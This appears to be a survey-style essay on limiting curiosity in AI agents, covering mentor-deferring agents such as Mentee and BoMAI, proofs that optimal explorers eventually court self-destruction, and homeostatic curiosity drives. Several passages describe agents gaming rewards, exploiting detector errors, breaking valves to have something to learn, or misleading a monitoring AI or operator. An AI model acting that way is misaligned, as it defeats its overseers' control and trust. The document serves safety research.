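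### What the researchers built in by hand

Ady and colleagues chose the square that triggers curiosity, so the agent doesn't work out for itself what it doesn't know. They also gave it the exact location of each answer and a perfect map, so that it could calculate the shortest route. They say they didn't try to solve the hard problems of recognising a good question and guessing where to find its answer.

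The agent also learns nothing at the target. It has no beliefs about a hidden fact, so reaching the square doesn't reduce any uncertainty. The experiments therefore show what happens to an agent's preferences when curiosity switches on and off, but not whether a machine can tell when it has a good enough answer.

This would be much harder in the greenhouse. A puddle would have to make the agent wonder about the valves, and the agent would have to decide which tests could settle the question and how much evidence was enough. Ady and colleagues note that people vary this standard a great deal. Someone may accept another person's word on one question and repeat an experiment several times for another. An agent that sets its own standard could decide that it isn't satisfied yet and keep testing, or redefine the question so that it always has more to find out.

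### A learned reward that stops exploring

A designer can also let training determine when exploration should end. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained a neural network to act as an agent's reward function. Each agent began its life with random behaviour and learned only from this network's rewards. The researchers adjusted the network to maximise something else, the total task reward that agents collected over their whole lives:

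J(η) = expected task reward over a lifetime

Here η stands for the network's adjustable numbers. After every five updates to an agent's behaviour, the training program calculated how a small change in η would have altered what the agent learned and how much task reward it earned. It then changed η in the direction that would have increased that reward. Calculating the effects over an agent's entire life was impractical, so a second network estimated how much task reward the rest of its life would bring.

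In one test, called Random ABC, the agent moved around a 5 × 5 room that contained three objects. An episode ended when the agent reached an object or after ten steps, and a lifetime had 50 episodes. At the start of each lifetime, the program drew the task reward for each object at random from a fixed range:

- A: between −1 and 1
- B: between −0.5 and 0
- C: between 0 and 0.5

These rewards stayed the same for the rest of the lifetime. An agent that always chose C would earn 0.25 per episode on average. If it tried A and C once each and then stuck with the better one, it would earn about 0.40 per episode from then on. So trying A was worthwhile, even though it was as likely to be bad as good.

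The network learned to reward this behaviour. In one example, A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. The network's rewards led the agent to A in the first episode and to C in the second. If the agent had gone to C first, the rewards led it to A next. From the third episode on, they favoured A. Averaged over 30 runs, agents trained this way did nearly as well as a strategy the researchers wrote by hand.

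The learned reward discouraged the agent from trying B, although B's exact value was also unknown. An agent that maximised information gain would try B to learn its value. But B can never be worth more than C, so knowing B's value couldn't improve the agent's choice. In principle, an agent that found A to be worth more than 0.5 would have no reason to test C either. This kind of curiosity serves the task and can end while some questions are unanswered, whereas Ady and colleagues' agent pursues every question that its trigger raises.

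In another test, the agent had to find an invisible goal in one of four rooms. The goal stayed in the same place throughout the agent's lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to return to the goal without exploring further. Two standard exploration bonuses, one for rarely visited places and one for prediction error, kept drawing the agent away after it had found the goal.

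Exploration sometimes resumed after it had ended. In a version of the object test with lifetimes of 1,000 episodes, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. The network learned when to expect the swaps, and a few episodes before each one it began to give negative rewards for the agent's usual choice. The agent's behaviour became more random, and it adapted quickly when the values changed.

The network needed a record of the agent's whole life to do this. When Zheng and colleagues gave it only the current step as input, performance fell sharply, because that input didn't show which objects or places the agent had already tried. A limit of this kind therefore depends on the network's memory, much as a cap on total information depends on an accurate record of what the agent has already learned.

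The learned reward also worked for new agents that could move diagonally, had left swapped with right and up with down, or used a different learning algorithm, though they all faced the same sort of task as the agents in training. In the four rooms, the network had learned to stop encouraging exploration after the first goal because every training lifetime had exactly one. If a designer added a second goal, the agent would probably never look for it. If a new goal had appeared in training each time the agent found one, the same method would probably have produced a reward that kept the agent searching.

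## An agent that leaves exploration to a human mentor

A designer can also make an agent explore less often as it has less to learn. Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), the reward-seeking descendant of KL-KSA, works this way. Its behaviour eventually becomes optimal in any computable world, which is a problem if the world contains dangers. Inq's designers therefore developed other agents that leave exploration to a human.

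### How Inq's exploration fades

At every step, Inq considers expeditions, which are plans for learning as much as possible over some number of steps m. It also considers expeditions that it could have begun a few steps earlier. It takes the next action of each expedition with probability

ρ = min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain}

where η sets how strongly the agent explores. The rest of the time, it takes the action that it expects to bring the most reward.

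The first term in the brackets keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1 and makes long expeditions rare. A three-step expedition has a probability of at most 1 in 36, and Inq decides again at each step, so the chance that it deliberately completes one is at most 1 in 46,656. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because an agent that committed to long expeditions would keep losing large amounts of reward.

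The information Inq expects to gain from exploring shrinks to zero over time, and its probability of exploring shrinks with it. This is because Inq's prior has finite entropy, which limits the total information it can expect to gain. If the expected gain from three-step expeditions kept returning to at least a tenth of a bit, Inq would have some fixed chance of completing one each time, so over an infinite lifetime it would expect to gain infinitely many bits.

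By then, even the most informative expedition would teach Inq very little, so it must already predict the results of every course of action quite accurately. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that in any computable environment, the value of its behaviour approaches the best value still achievable from its current position, with probability 1. The proof requires that Inq doesn't become increasingly farsighted over time.

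Asymptotic optimality is judged from the agent's current position. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that destroys itself on the first step is therefore also asymptotically optimal, because it then gets zero reward whatever it does.

Exploration can also become rarer over time without ever stopping. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores about 14 times in its first million steps, about 21 times in its first billion, and infinitely many times if it runs forever.

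### Why an optimal agent must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that this persistence is dangerous. Its main theorem applies when the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment and its real environment contains no "heaven", meaning no way to get nearly maximal reward forever.

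The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose the greenhouse has a boiler, and the action is to turn it to full pressure on a cold morning.

1. Assume that cold mornings keep coming but the agent takes this action only five times in its whole life.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the agent takes the action a sixth time. After that, it gets maximal reward forever.
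3. A computer could simulate the second world, so the agent's guarantee of optimality has to hold there too.
4. The agent never makes the sixth attempt, so it would observe the same things in both worlds and behave in the same way.
5. In the second world, it would therefore pass up heaven on every cold morning. Its actual rewards would stay well below the maximum, because the real world has no heaven. This contradicts the guarantee.

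The same argument works for any number of attempts, so the agent must turn the boiler to full pressure infinitely often. The argument also works for any other plan that a computer could follow, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. For plans with several steps, the proof adds one step at a time.

The rest is simple. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, then

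chance of surviving n attempts ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 1,000, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. It can survive forever only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself, for example because it has permanently lost access to the boiler and everything else that could destroy it. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, since a capable agent in the real world would have to lose many abilities before it could no longer destroy itself.

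The theorem covers any event that the agent's history could reveal, not just its own destruction. If flooding the greenhouse is such an event, the agent will eventually either flood it or run out of recognisable opportunities to do so. The result is slightly weaker for agents that become optimal only on average over time, because opportunities may continue if they become rare enough.

The theorem doesn't say how long any of this takes, and its conclusion comes from the guarantee of optimality, not from curiosity itself. AIXI, the ideal reward-seeker, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a safe button always gives a reward of ½. A second button either never gives a reward or begins to give 1 after an unknown delay. If an agent like AIXI tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, it can become 99% sure that the button will never give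 a reward. It then stops testing, because another test is worth at most 0.46, less than the safe button's ½. It may miss a lot of reward this way, but Cohen and colleagues consider such behaviour reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out.

### Mentee asks instead of experimenting

The same paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. The mentor could be a person or an existing program that people trust. At each step, Mentee defers with probability

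β = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) × G(m, k)}

The sum runs over every number of steps m and every starting point k from 0 to m − 1 steps ago. G(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of the mentor's choices. Because the weights add up to 1, if η is 0.1, Mentee defers 20% of the time when it expects 2 bits per step over every period, and 1% of the time when it expects 0.1 bits per step.

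Inq's curiosity determines both when it explores and what it tries, whereas Mentee's determines only when it explores, because the mentor chooses what to try. Mentee's curiosity covers the mentor's habits as well as the world.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee deferring to its mentor falls to zero, and that the value of its behaviour eventually at least matches the mentor's. The second result is an achievement only because Mentee defers less and less, since an agent that always deferred would match its mentor trivially. Mentee can also do better than the mentor, because it uses what it has learned to plan for reward.

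They tested Mentee in AIXIjs, in a 10 × 10 gridworld like KL-KSA's but with traps. Each tile had a 20% chance of containing a trap. A trap gave a reward of −30 at every step forever, while a payout from a dispenser gave 1. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Mentee planned six steps ahead and initially treated 15¹⁰⁰ possible mentor policies as equally likely, an uncertainty of about 391 bits.

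Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). The other three agents explored until they fell into traps. The experiment demonstrates the idea clearly, but in a world that suits it very well, because the mentor had perfect knowledge of the only danger and the list of possible policies included the mentor's own.

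### BoMAI and the sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) combines a mentor with a restriction on the agent's surroundings. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a theoretical general AI that communicates by text from a computer in a sealed room. A human operator in the room types in observations and rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends and BoMAI gets zero reward for the remaining steps.

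BoMAI maximizes only the reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then nothing can change the episode's rewards. It should therefore gain no reward from power outside the room.

The mentor is a different person from the operator and takes over for whole episodes. At the start of each one, BoMAI defers with probability

p = min{1, η × expected information gain}

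Here the gain is how much BoMAI expects to learn about the world and the mentor from letting the mentor choose the actions for one episode. The rule is simpler than Mentee's because BoMAI never plans beyond the end of an episode.

The prior's entropy H also limits how often BoMAI defers. An episode with the mentor is worth at least p/η bits, and the agent chooses one with probability p, so it expects to gain at least p²/η bits from the mentor each time. All these gains together can't exceed H, so by the agent's own estimate

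expected sum of p² over all episodes ≤ ηH

If η is 0.1 and H is 1,000 bits, p should exceed 10% in no more than 10,000 episodes on average. The limit can be far looser in the real world, because the matching step in the proof for Mentee divides the entropy by the prior probability of the true world and mentor, which could be tiny.

Even this limit doesn't end the mentor's work. A 1/i probability of deferring to the mentor in episode i satisfies it, yet the expected number of deferrals would still grow without bound. People could stop the deferrals by dismissing the mentor once they are satisfied with BoMAI, as Cohen and colleagues suggest, but they would then lose any guarantee of further improvement.

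The room helps only if the agent has the right beliefs about it. BoMAI might believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, and try to trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes this number. Cohen and colleagues therefore give a lower prior probability to models that use more memory during an episode, assuming that modelling the outside world's reactions takes extra memory. With a severe enough penalty, the agent probably eventually plans only with models that give it no reason to interfere outside. They can offer only informal arguments about its behaviour before then.

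### What a mentor costs

An agent of this kind can remain ignorant of anything its mentor never does. Suppose a gardener only ever tests valves 1 to 4 out of eight. If the leak is in one of the other four, the greenhouse agent still has 2 bits of uncertainty but expects to learn nothing more about the leak from the gardener, so it has no further reason to ask. Cohen and colleagues note in the paper on Mentee that the expected gain from asking goes to zero, but the agent's entropy in general does not.

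The mentor also has to be safe, though not especially skilled. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot as the mentor for flying and a surgeon for surgery. They would prefer to let the agent act and have the mentor veto its mistakes if the mentor could recognise every dangerous action in advance. But a dangerous plan may be so complicated that a person would never think of it and would not recognise the danger if the agent proposed it. A mentor who only vetoes might therefore approve such a plan, but one who chooses the actions is unlikely to carry it out by accident.

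This protection ends when the agent acts for itself. Mentee's designers say that only its exploration is safe, because it could misjudge an untested action and destroy itself while pursuing reward. It might also run its own experiments to gain reward. In the example with the two buttons, suppose an agent that has just started believes there is a 25% chance that the second button gives reward immediately. It expects 0.59 if it tries that button and 0.5 if it never does. An agent that plans for reward as Mentee does would therefore press the second button without consulting anyone. Leaving exploration to a mentor doesn't stop an agent from running experiments that it finds useful for some other goal.

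The guarantees also require that the agent's prior has finite entropy and gives nonzero probability to the true world and the mentor's true policy. A prior over all computable worlds and policies can meet these conditions, but no real computer could use it.

### Later agents that ask for help

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses the danger from the agent's own actions. The agent considers its most probable world-models, for example enough of them to reach a combined probability of 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among them. To decide whether to defer to a mentor, it draws one possible world and one possible mentor from its beliefs and estimates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case result by more than a random margin. If the margin is drawn from between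 0 and 2, the mentor's estimated value is 0.8 and the agent's worst case is 0.6, the agent defers 10% of the time.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and defers to the mentor less and less. If it is pessimistic enough, it will also probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody told it that the event was bad, though the mentor might still cause it. The agent asks for help because the mentor might earn more reward, not because the agent would learn something, so it no longer has a curiosity objective. Like Mentee, it must give some probability to the true world and the mentor's true policy from the start.

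Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the prior with the assumption that an action the mentor takes in one situation is about as safe in similar ones. They show that an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is still almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor would always avoid one. If the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn, however, both the risk the agent adds to the mentor's own and the share of steps on which it asks can shrink towards zero over longer lifetimes.

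In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to reward. Their agent picks an action, then asks for help unless the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar enough situation. It also occasionally asks at random. They compare the agent with a mentor who started from the same place, so an agent that ruins the greenhouse on the first day is still compared with a mentor whose greenhouse is healthy. Mentee's guarantee would instead compare it with a mentor working in the ruined greenhouse.

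This is a real improvement, but it can take a great deal of the mentor's time. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on questions over T steps grows as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

Ignoring constants, this allows about 32,000 questions in a million steps when n is 1, and about 534,000 when n is 10. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Building such a detector is still a major open problem. Because the agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never from rewards, it cannot learn to do better than the mentor.

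Plaut and colleagues also describe a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy that does allow this. Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. But the proof covers only a finite number of situations and hypotheses.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why keeping the agent close to a trained model of the mentor, which might seem easier, can fail. A Bayesian imitator is uncertain what the mentor would do in a new situation, so it gives some probability to things the mentor would never do. Suppose "act normally until the first snowfall, then pursue reward at any cost" takes 20 more bits of program to describe than ordinary behaviour. Before the first snowfall, nothing in the mentor's record counts against this hypothesis, so the imitator keeps giving it about a millionth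 of the probability of ordinary behaviour. An agent that follows this plan then incurs a penalty of only about 20 bits for departing from the imitator, however much data the imitator has seen.

Cohen and colleagues found signs of this problem when they fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning, though the results were bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks the person for help when it is uncertain. This avoids the problem in theory, but the ideal version is intractable, and they could not test it.

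## A limited curiosity drive in a brain-like AGI

No real computer could use the prior over whole worlds that Mentee and its relatives start with. Steven Byrnes considers a more realistic learner, a hypothetical general AI that he calls a brain-like AGI. It would learn by model-based reinforcement learning, as he argues the human brain does. It would build a model of the world from experience, plan with it, and learn from rewards which plans to prefer. At first it would know nothing, so it would need some reason to explore.

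### The part that issues rewards

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. Its outputs are random and useless early in life but improve with experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes specify most of its circuits, which produce innate reactions and send rewards to the learning subsystem. A human cortex and a squirrel cortex may run similar learning algorithms, but the human steering subsystem might reward high social status, while the squirrel's might reward burying nuts in the autumn.

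Programmers would write an AI's steering subsystem, including the reward function. They could include human drives such as sympathy, or drives that no animal has, such as one to increase a company's bank balance. In the January 2026 revision of his account, Byrnes tentatively puts curiosity in a smaller group of drives that an AGI needs to become intelligent at all. If he is right, programmers could build a working AGI without sympathy, but probably not without curiosity.

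### Curiosity early in training

Suppose an AGI already knows a lot about the world and is trying to invent a better solar cell. It would look for new information because it has learned that this helps. Byrnes thinks programmers could probably turn off its curiosity drive at this point. An AGI that has just started hasn't learned that exploring is useful, so the steering subsystem has to reward it for exploring. His proposal amounts to a stopping condition that depends on how much the AGI can do, not on whether it has answered a particular question. Turning off the reward might not remove what the AGI has already learned to value.

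Byrnes also thinks that curiosity alone would be undirected. An AGI driven only by curiosity might study the shapes of clouds and ignore people and technology, or spend eternity running Rule 110 in its head. Rule 110 is a simple rule for repeatedly recolouring a row of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. It produces patterns so complicated that there is no general shortcut for predicting them.

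An ideal Bayesian agent such as KL-KSA would gain nothing by running a rule it already knew, because it would already know all the consequences. A real learner would not know them all, so its predictions could keep improving for as long as it studied the patterns, and it would keep receiving any reward for improvement. The limit that entropy sets on an ideal agent's curiosity therefore doesn't prevent a real learner from studying the patterns indefinitely.

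The steering subsystem could issue this reward without understanding what the AGI was thinking about. It would need only the size of the improvement, which is a number, and Byrnes expects some of the subsystem's inputs to come from activity in the learning subsystem. Rewarding only improvements on a chosen subject is much harder.

### Directing curiosity

Byrnes suggests adding an innate drive to pay attention to certain things, such as human activities, human language or technology. Babies seem to have something similar. Evidence from newborns suggests that the human brainstem directs attention to faces and the sound of speech. Like curiosity, this drive might be necessary only early in training.

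Byrnes proposes the drive to make an AGI capable, not to restrain it, and he doesn't give a formula. A designer who wanted to turn it into a domain restriction could try at least three:

added: reward = learning + 3 × speech

multiplied: reward = learning × speech

targeted: reward = improvement in predicting speech

Here "learning" is the number of bits the AGI learns in an hour, on any subject, and "speech" is 1 if a detector picks up someone talking and 0 otherwise. Suppose the AGI can learn 2 bits an hour from Rule 110, or 0.5 bits an hour from listening to people.

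| What the AGI does for an hour | Added | Multiplied | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies Rule 110 in silence | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Listens to people | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Studies Rule 110 with a radio on | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Under the first two formulas, the AGI does best by turning on a radio and ignoring it, because the detector registers what the AGI hears, which may be unrelated to what it is learning. The third formula avoids this because it works like a learning target and counts only improvements in predicting speech. But people talk about almost everything, so an AGI that wants to predict their next words has a reason to learn about any subject they discuss, including their private lives.

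### What a detector can recognise

A narrower restriction is harder to write, because the steering subsystem has no direct access to the concepts the learning subsystem forms. Byrnes gives the example of a mouse that runs away from birds. An expanding dark shape overhead often means a bird is attacking. The mouse's visual cortex may learn to recognise such shapes, but the genes can't specify in advance which neurons will do so. The brainstem therefore has its own, cruder visual system, which connects directly to the circuit for running away.

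Programmers would have the same problem with a concept such as "solar cell", because they would write the reward function before the AGI had learned the concept. For speech, they can supply a separate detector, which Byrnes considers trivial to build with today's tools. But questions about solar cells have no characteristic sound or shape to detect. A useful fact might come from a chemistry paper that never mentions solar cells, or from an hour of silent thought. A designer could try several kinds of detector, but each would make its own mistakes.

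| Detector | What it might wrongly accept | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sound classifier for speech | A radio that nobody is listening to | Writing and sign language |
| Filter for words such as "photovoltaic" | A solar company's payroll records | A relevant paper that uses other words |
| Separate AI that reads the AGI's notes | Notes that only sound relevant | Basic research whose use isn't yet obvious |
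| Probe that looks for the concept inside the AGI | Idle thoughts about solar cells during other work | The same concept after further learning has changed it |

The separate AI is probably the best of these at judging a subject, but it judges only what it can read, so the AGI could mislead it by adding a sentence about solar cells to notes on something else. Even if the separate AI judges the subject correctly, it could reward something harmful, such as stealing a rival laboratory's data on solar cells.

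A probe comes closest to what the designer wants, but Byrnes warns against relying on this sort of inspection. The AGI's model of the world would have millions of unlabelled entries and would keep changing, so programmers might have to pause it repeatedly to find the concept again, while a less careful company could let its own AGI run at full speed. A reader suggested starting with a trained model and having the steering subsystem point to concepts in it, and Byrnes replied that he has a similar plan. Starting with a trained model would let programmers look for the concept before turning on the reward, but it wouldn't keep the concept from changing later.

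Byrnes notes that a speech detector doesn't have to be perfect. This is reasonable if its job is to get an AGI started, since a child who sometimes listens to a parrot still learns to talk. A detector used as a safety limit has to be much more accurate. Suppose a solar cell detector is right 99% of the time, whatever the AGI is doing, and the AGI spends 1% of its time on solar cells. Half of the activity it accepts as work on solar cells would then be something else. An AGI that seeks reward could make this worse by looking for the detector's mistakes. If the detector wrongly accepted even one inexhaustible subject, such as Rule 110, the AGI's curiosity would again be unlimited.

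### A hunger for information

Even with a perfect detector, the AGI could keep studying solar cells forever. Hunger suggests a way to end this, because food stops being rewarding once an animal has had enough. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe this mathematically. Their theory gives each bodily variable, such as blood sugar or temperature, an ideal level called a set point. The drive measures how far the body is from all its set points:

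D(h) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = D(before) − D(after)

Here hᵢ is the current level of variable i and hᵢ* is its set point. The numbers n and m determine how the drive grows with the deficit, and the theory fits animal behaviour best when n > m > 1. When every variable is at its set point, the drive is zero and the animal cannot earn any more reward.

Keramati and Gutkin note that they haven't extended the theory to the reward of novelty, so applying it to curiosity is only an illustration. Others have applied it beyond bodily needs, however. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) mention a proposal that people's financial goals act as set points for money.

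Suppose the greenhouse agent has a single need, for information, with a set point of 3 bits. If n is 4 and m is 2, its drive is the square of its deficit. It starts with no information, so its drive is 9. Three tests that each halve the candidates provide one bit each, lowering the drive to 4, 1 and 0 and bringing rewards of 5, 3 and 1. With an ordinary cap, all three bits would be worth the same. Here each bit is worth less than the one before, so other motives can outweigh the agent's curiosity more easily as it nears the set point.

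The agent is also risk-averse. A certain gain of 1.5 bits lowers its drive from 9 to 2.25, which gives a reward of 6.75. An even chance of gaining all 3 bits or nothing gives an average reward of 4.5. With an ordinary 3-bit cap, the two plans would be equally good.

The squared deficit can also discourage excessive checking. If the need is to know whether a particular valve is leaking, the drive is 0.009 after two agreeing readings from the gauge that is wrong 10% of the time. A third reading would probably bring the drive close to zero, but if it disagreed, the drive would rise to 0.22. On average, the drive would rise to 0.024, so an agent that looks only one reading ahead would stop. An agent that plans further ahead may continue, because it can expect more readings to lower the drive again after a disagreement.

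If any kind of information counts towards the 3 bits, the agent can also overshoot the set point. A fourth bit would raise its drive from 0 to 1, giving a reward of −1, just as an animal gets a negative reward for overeating in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. A sated agent would then have a reason to avoid information, as some capped agents do. The designer could fix this by counting only shortfalls towards the drive, which would work much like a cap.

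But the penalty for learning too much also keeps the agent from wanting entertaining facts forever. Keramati and Gutkin explain overeating by supposing that very tasty food brings a fixed extra reward T at each helping, however full the animal is. With a squared deficit, this has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the amount of nutrition in a helping. If the greenhouse agent got an extra reward of 2 for every entertaining 1-bit fact, its set point would rise from 3 bits to 4. If each fact contained only a tenth of a bit, the set point would rise to 13, so a stream of entertaining trivia would push the agent further past its original set point than a few substantial facts would.

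The agent also has to measure correctly how much it learns. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals judge food by its taste before they have digested it, which would explain why saccharin is rewarding even though it contains no energy. An agent that judged sources by how informative they seemed might likewise keep returning to ones it learned nothing from.

### When the hunger comes back

A designer might want curiosity to return after it is satisfied, as hunger does after a meal, so that the agent keeps learning. Suppose the greenhouse agent's information level falls by 1 bit a day. Each day its drive rises from 0 to 1, which lowers its reward by 1 unit, and learning another bit restores that unit. Its total reward never exceeds the 9 units it could earn at the start, but it has a drive to learn another bit every day for as long as it runs. If the code rewarded the agent when the drive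 fell but didn't penalize it when the drive rose, its total reward would also be unlimited.

The agent's drive grows when it can't find anything to learn. After ten days its deficit is 10 bits and its drive is 100, so the next bit is worth 19 units and ending the whole deficit is worth 100. An agent that valued a rescue at 10 units would put the rescue first when its drive was 9, but might not after ten days without information. The designer can prevent this by capping the deficit. The storeroom full of switches caused a similar problem for KL-KSA.

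A need for information that keeps returning also causes problems in a narrow domain. If only information about leaks counts, the agent has nothing to learn once it has found the leak, and its unmet need grows every day. It could satisfy that need for a while by breaking a valve at random and then finding out which one it had broken. The designer could instead make the need return only when a person asks a new question. If the reward is calculated correctly, each question would reduce the agent's reward until it found the answer, so the agent would have no reason to provoke questions and might even prefer that nobody asked any.

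### Experiments with a need to explore

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested needs of this kind in small grid worlds. In the main task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It had needs to explore, to grasp objects and to open doors. Seeing a new view reduced the need to explore, and all three needs grew back at a fixed rate. Each need started at 0.5, so the drive, which was the sum of their squares, started at 0.75. Metoyer proved that an agent could never earn more than 0.75 from its needs in one episode.

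When the needs grew back slowly, all 20 agents in one set of runs learned the task, compared with 11 of 20 when the only reward was for reaching the goal. Most of this improvement seems to have come from the needs to grasp and open, which led the agents towards the key and the door. When Metoyer kept only the need to explore, 11 of 20 agents learned the task at the slowest rate of regrowth and none did at a faster one. With a standard bonus for rarely seen views, which had no set point, 17 of 20 learned it. This suggests that making curiosity satiable may weaken exploration early in training, when Byrnes thinks an AGI needs it most.

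When needs grew back faster, some agents also repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, which kept satisfying the need to grasp. None of 20 agents did this when each need grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. The agents that did this lost reward overall because their other two needs stayed close to the maximum. In a second task, agents stopped this kind of repetition during training.

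Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all their needs to zero. With this action, only 2 of 80 agents learned the first task and none of 20 learned the second. Without it, 71 of 80 learned the first and all 20 learned the second. The agents that failed earned a total reward of about 0.7, although the best plans, which used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal, would have earned at least 1.46. The failing agents' needs stayed low and their behaviour stayed close to random. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 helped only slightly. A low ceiling on the reward for curiosity therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to do anything else.

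Other researchers use similar language for designs without satiety. In *Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning with homeostatic regulation*, Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018) reward an agent for going where its predictions are poor but the situation is still fairly familiar. This helps the agent concentrate on difficult places, such as doorways between rooms, but the design has no set point. *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2018) reports that agents with a form of boredom learned better models of their world than other curious agents, though this boredom doesn't end their curiosity.

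### Doing without a curiosity drive

All these limits assume that an AGI needs a curiosity drive. *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* disputes this by separating three things that people call curiosity: a pleasure they value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of useful behaviours such as investigating surprises. An AI probably needs the behaviours, but it could work out that they are useful without having the drive or enjoying the results.

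*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes an AI that estimates the value of information, meaning how much better it could pursue its goals if it knew something. Such an AI could still make the kind of discovery a person makes out of curiosity, such as finding buried treasure by poking at an odd patch of earth. It could notice that such investigations sometimes turn up something valuable and adopt a policy of checking odd patches whenever this takes little effort.

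For example, suppose the greenhouse agent wants to stop the leak and each new valve costs 10 units. Without tests, it would replace valves one at a time until the leak stopped, which would take 4.5 valves and cost 45 units on average. A test that halves the candidates reduces the average cost to 25 units, so the test is worth 20. The next two tests are worth 10 and 5. After that, the agent knows which valve to replace, so further tests are worth nothing to it. Learning the age of the lamps is worth nothing to it at any stage.

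This agent stops looking for information even though it has no cap or set point, but how much it wants to know depends on the cost of the valves. If a mistake cost a million times more, each test would be worth a million times more to the agent, as would a recording of the staff's conversations. A limit on a curiosity drive does not affect how much information an agent seeks as a means to something else. If programmers turned off the drive once an AGI was working on solar cells, as Byrnes suggests, the AGI could still want a great deal of information.

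The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that trained agents will learn to be curious only if this brings them more reward. Many won't need to, because they can learn from records of human behaviour, practise in simulations or share experience with thousands of copies. A fleet of robots could explore even if none of them were curious. Each one would act on a different theory about the world until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the shared model would learn from the result. The fleet might learn a lot this way, but robots acting on wrong theories could endanger people nearby.

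One commenter on *A mind needn't be curious* asked how an AI would become intelligent enough to plan its own investigations. Byrnes raises the same problem to argue for a curiosity drive early in training. The disagreement seems to be mostly about where an AI's first knowledge comes from. Language models get theirs from human writing, and Branwen points out that GPT-4 did very well with no built-in drives of this kind. Byrnes is concerned with an AGI that learns from scratch. His argument is convincing for that design, but it doesn't show that every general AI needs to be curious.

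*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* adds that an AI with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation of the value of information. This is less convincing, because the essay also argues that an AI that wants only titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, since there would then be fewer cubes. By that reasoning, an AI that valued learning for its own sake would refuse to give up its curiosity. Replacement is more likely if the AI regards the drive as a distraction from its other goals. It would then lose the set point along with the drive, and those other goals would determine how much information it wanted.

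## Whether a learning agent keeps the limits it was trained with

Caps, domain restrictions and set points all limit how much reward an agent can get by learning. But a general learner acts on the desires it has learned, so these limits protect people only if those desires are limited in the same way.

Suppose a company trains a brain-like AGI to look after greenhouses and limits its curiosity reward in several ways. Staff post questions such as "which of the eight valves is leaking?" The AGI earns one unit of reward for each bit it learns about the answer, up to 3 units per question. A classifier checks that the work is about leaks. The reward for a question ends when the AGI's remaining uncertainty falls below 0.1 bits.

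### Many desires fit the same reward

Byrnes describes an AGI of this sort as learning in two ways, by updating its beliefs about the world and by updating its desires. A person who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains only a belief, while a person who enjoys a new hobby also gains a desire to do it again.

The greenhouse AGI's desires are in its learned value function. In a simple version, each time the AGI tries an activity, it adjusts the value V of that activity by

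change in V = α × (reward − V)

where α is the learning rate. The AGI learns from the rewards it receives and not from the code that calculates them, so it may never learn the rule the company had in mind. It might come to want any of these things:

- to know which valve is leaking
- to know about plumbing
- to run tests
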